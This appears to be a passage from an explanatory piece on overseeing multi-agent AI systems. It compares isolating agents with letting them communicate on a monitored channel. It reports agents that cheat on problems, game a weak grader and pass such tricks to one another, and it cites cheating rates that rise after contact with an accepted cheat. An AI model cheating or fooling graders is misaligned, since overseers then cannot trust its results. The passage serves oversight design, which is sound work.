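Phased work is easier to arrange with agents than with people, because a human reviewer cannot forget what a colleague has said. Lattimer and colleagues point out that an operator can roll an agent back, replay it or copy it. The ticket company could save a copy of its reviewer before the reviewer reads the coder's comments, and go back to that copy if the company later doubts the verdict.

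Starting over with a new agent can also limit the damage after harmful contact between agents. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty shared record. The cheating rate on this problem was 70% among agents whose first record had contained an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. Most of the influence was therefore in the agent's context, which the operator can discard.

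### Choosing for each purpose

Isolation suits work that needs independent results, such as repeated test runs and separate reviews of the same code. It is also better for protecting passwords and customer data, because a warning after a leak comes too late. Isolation is better, too, when the operator knows that its grader is weak but cannot yet fix it, because if the agents could communicate, a trick that one of them found for fooling the grader would spread to the others.

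Open, monitored communication suits work in which agents have to fit their results together, such as building one program, and long searches that they can divide up and specialise in. It also suits groups whose misconduct is visible mainly to other members, as the false proofs were. Besides recording messages, the operator must have a person or program that can act on a complaint before the damage is done, and the agents should know that this person or program will act on complaints.

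Many systems need both isolation and monitored communication at different points. The ticket company could let its coders discuss the seat map on a monitored board, keep the reviewer off that board until it has recorded its verdict, and let all of them directly contact an engineer who can stop a release.
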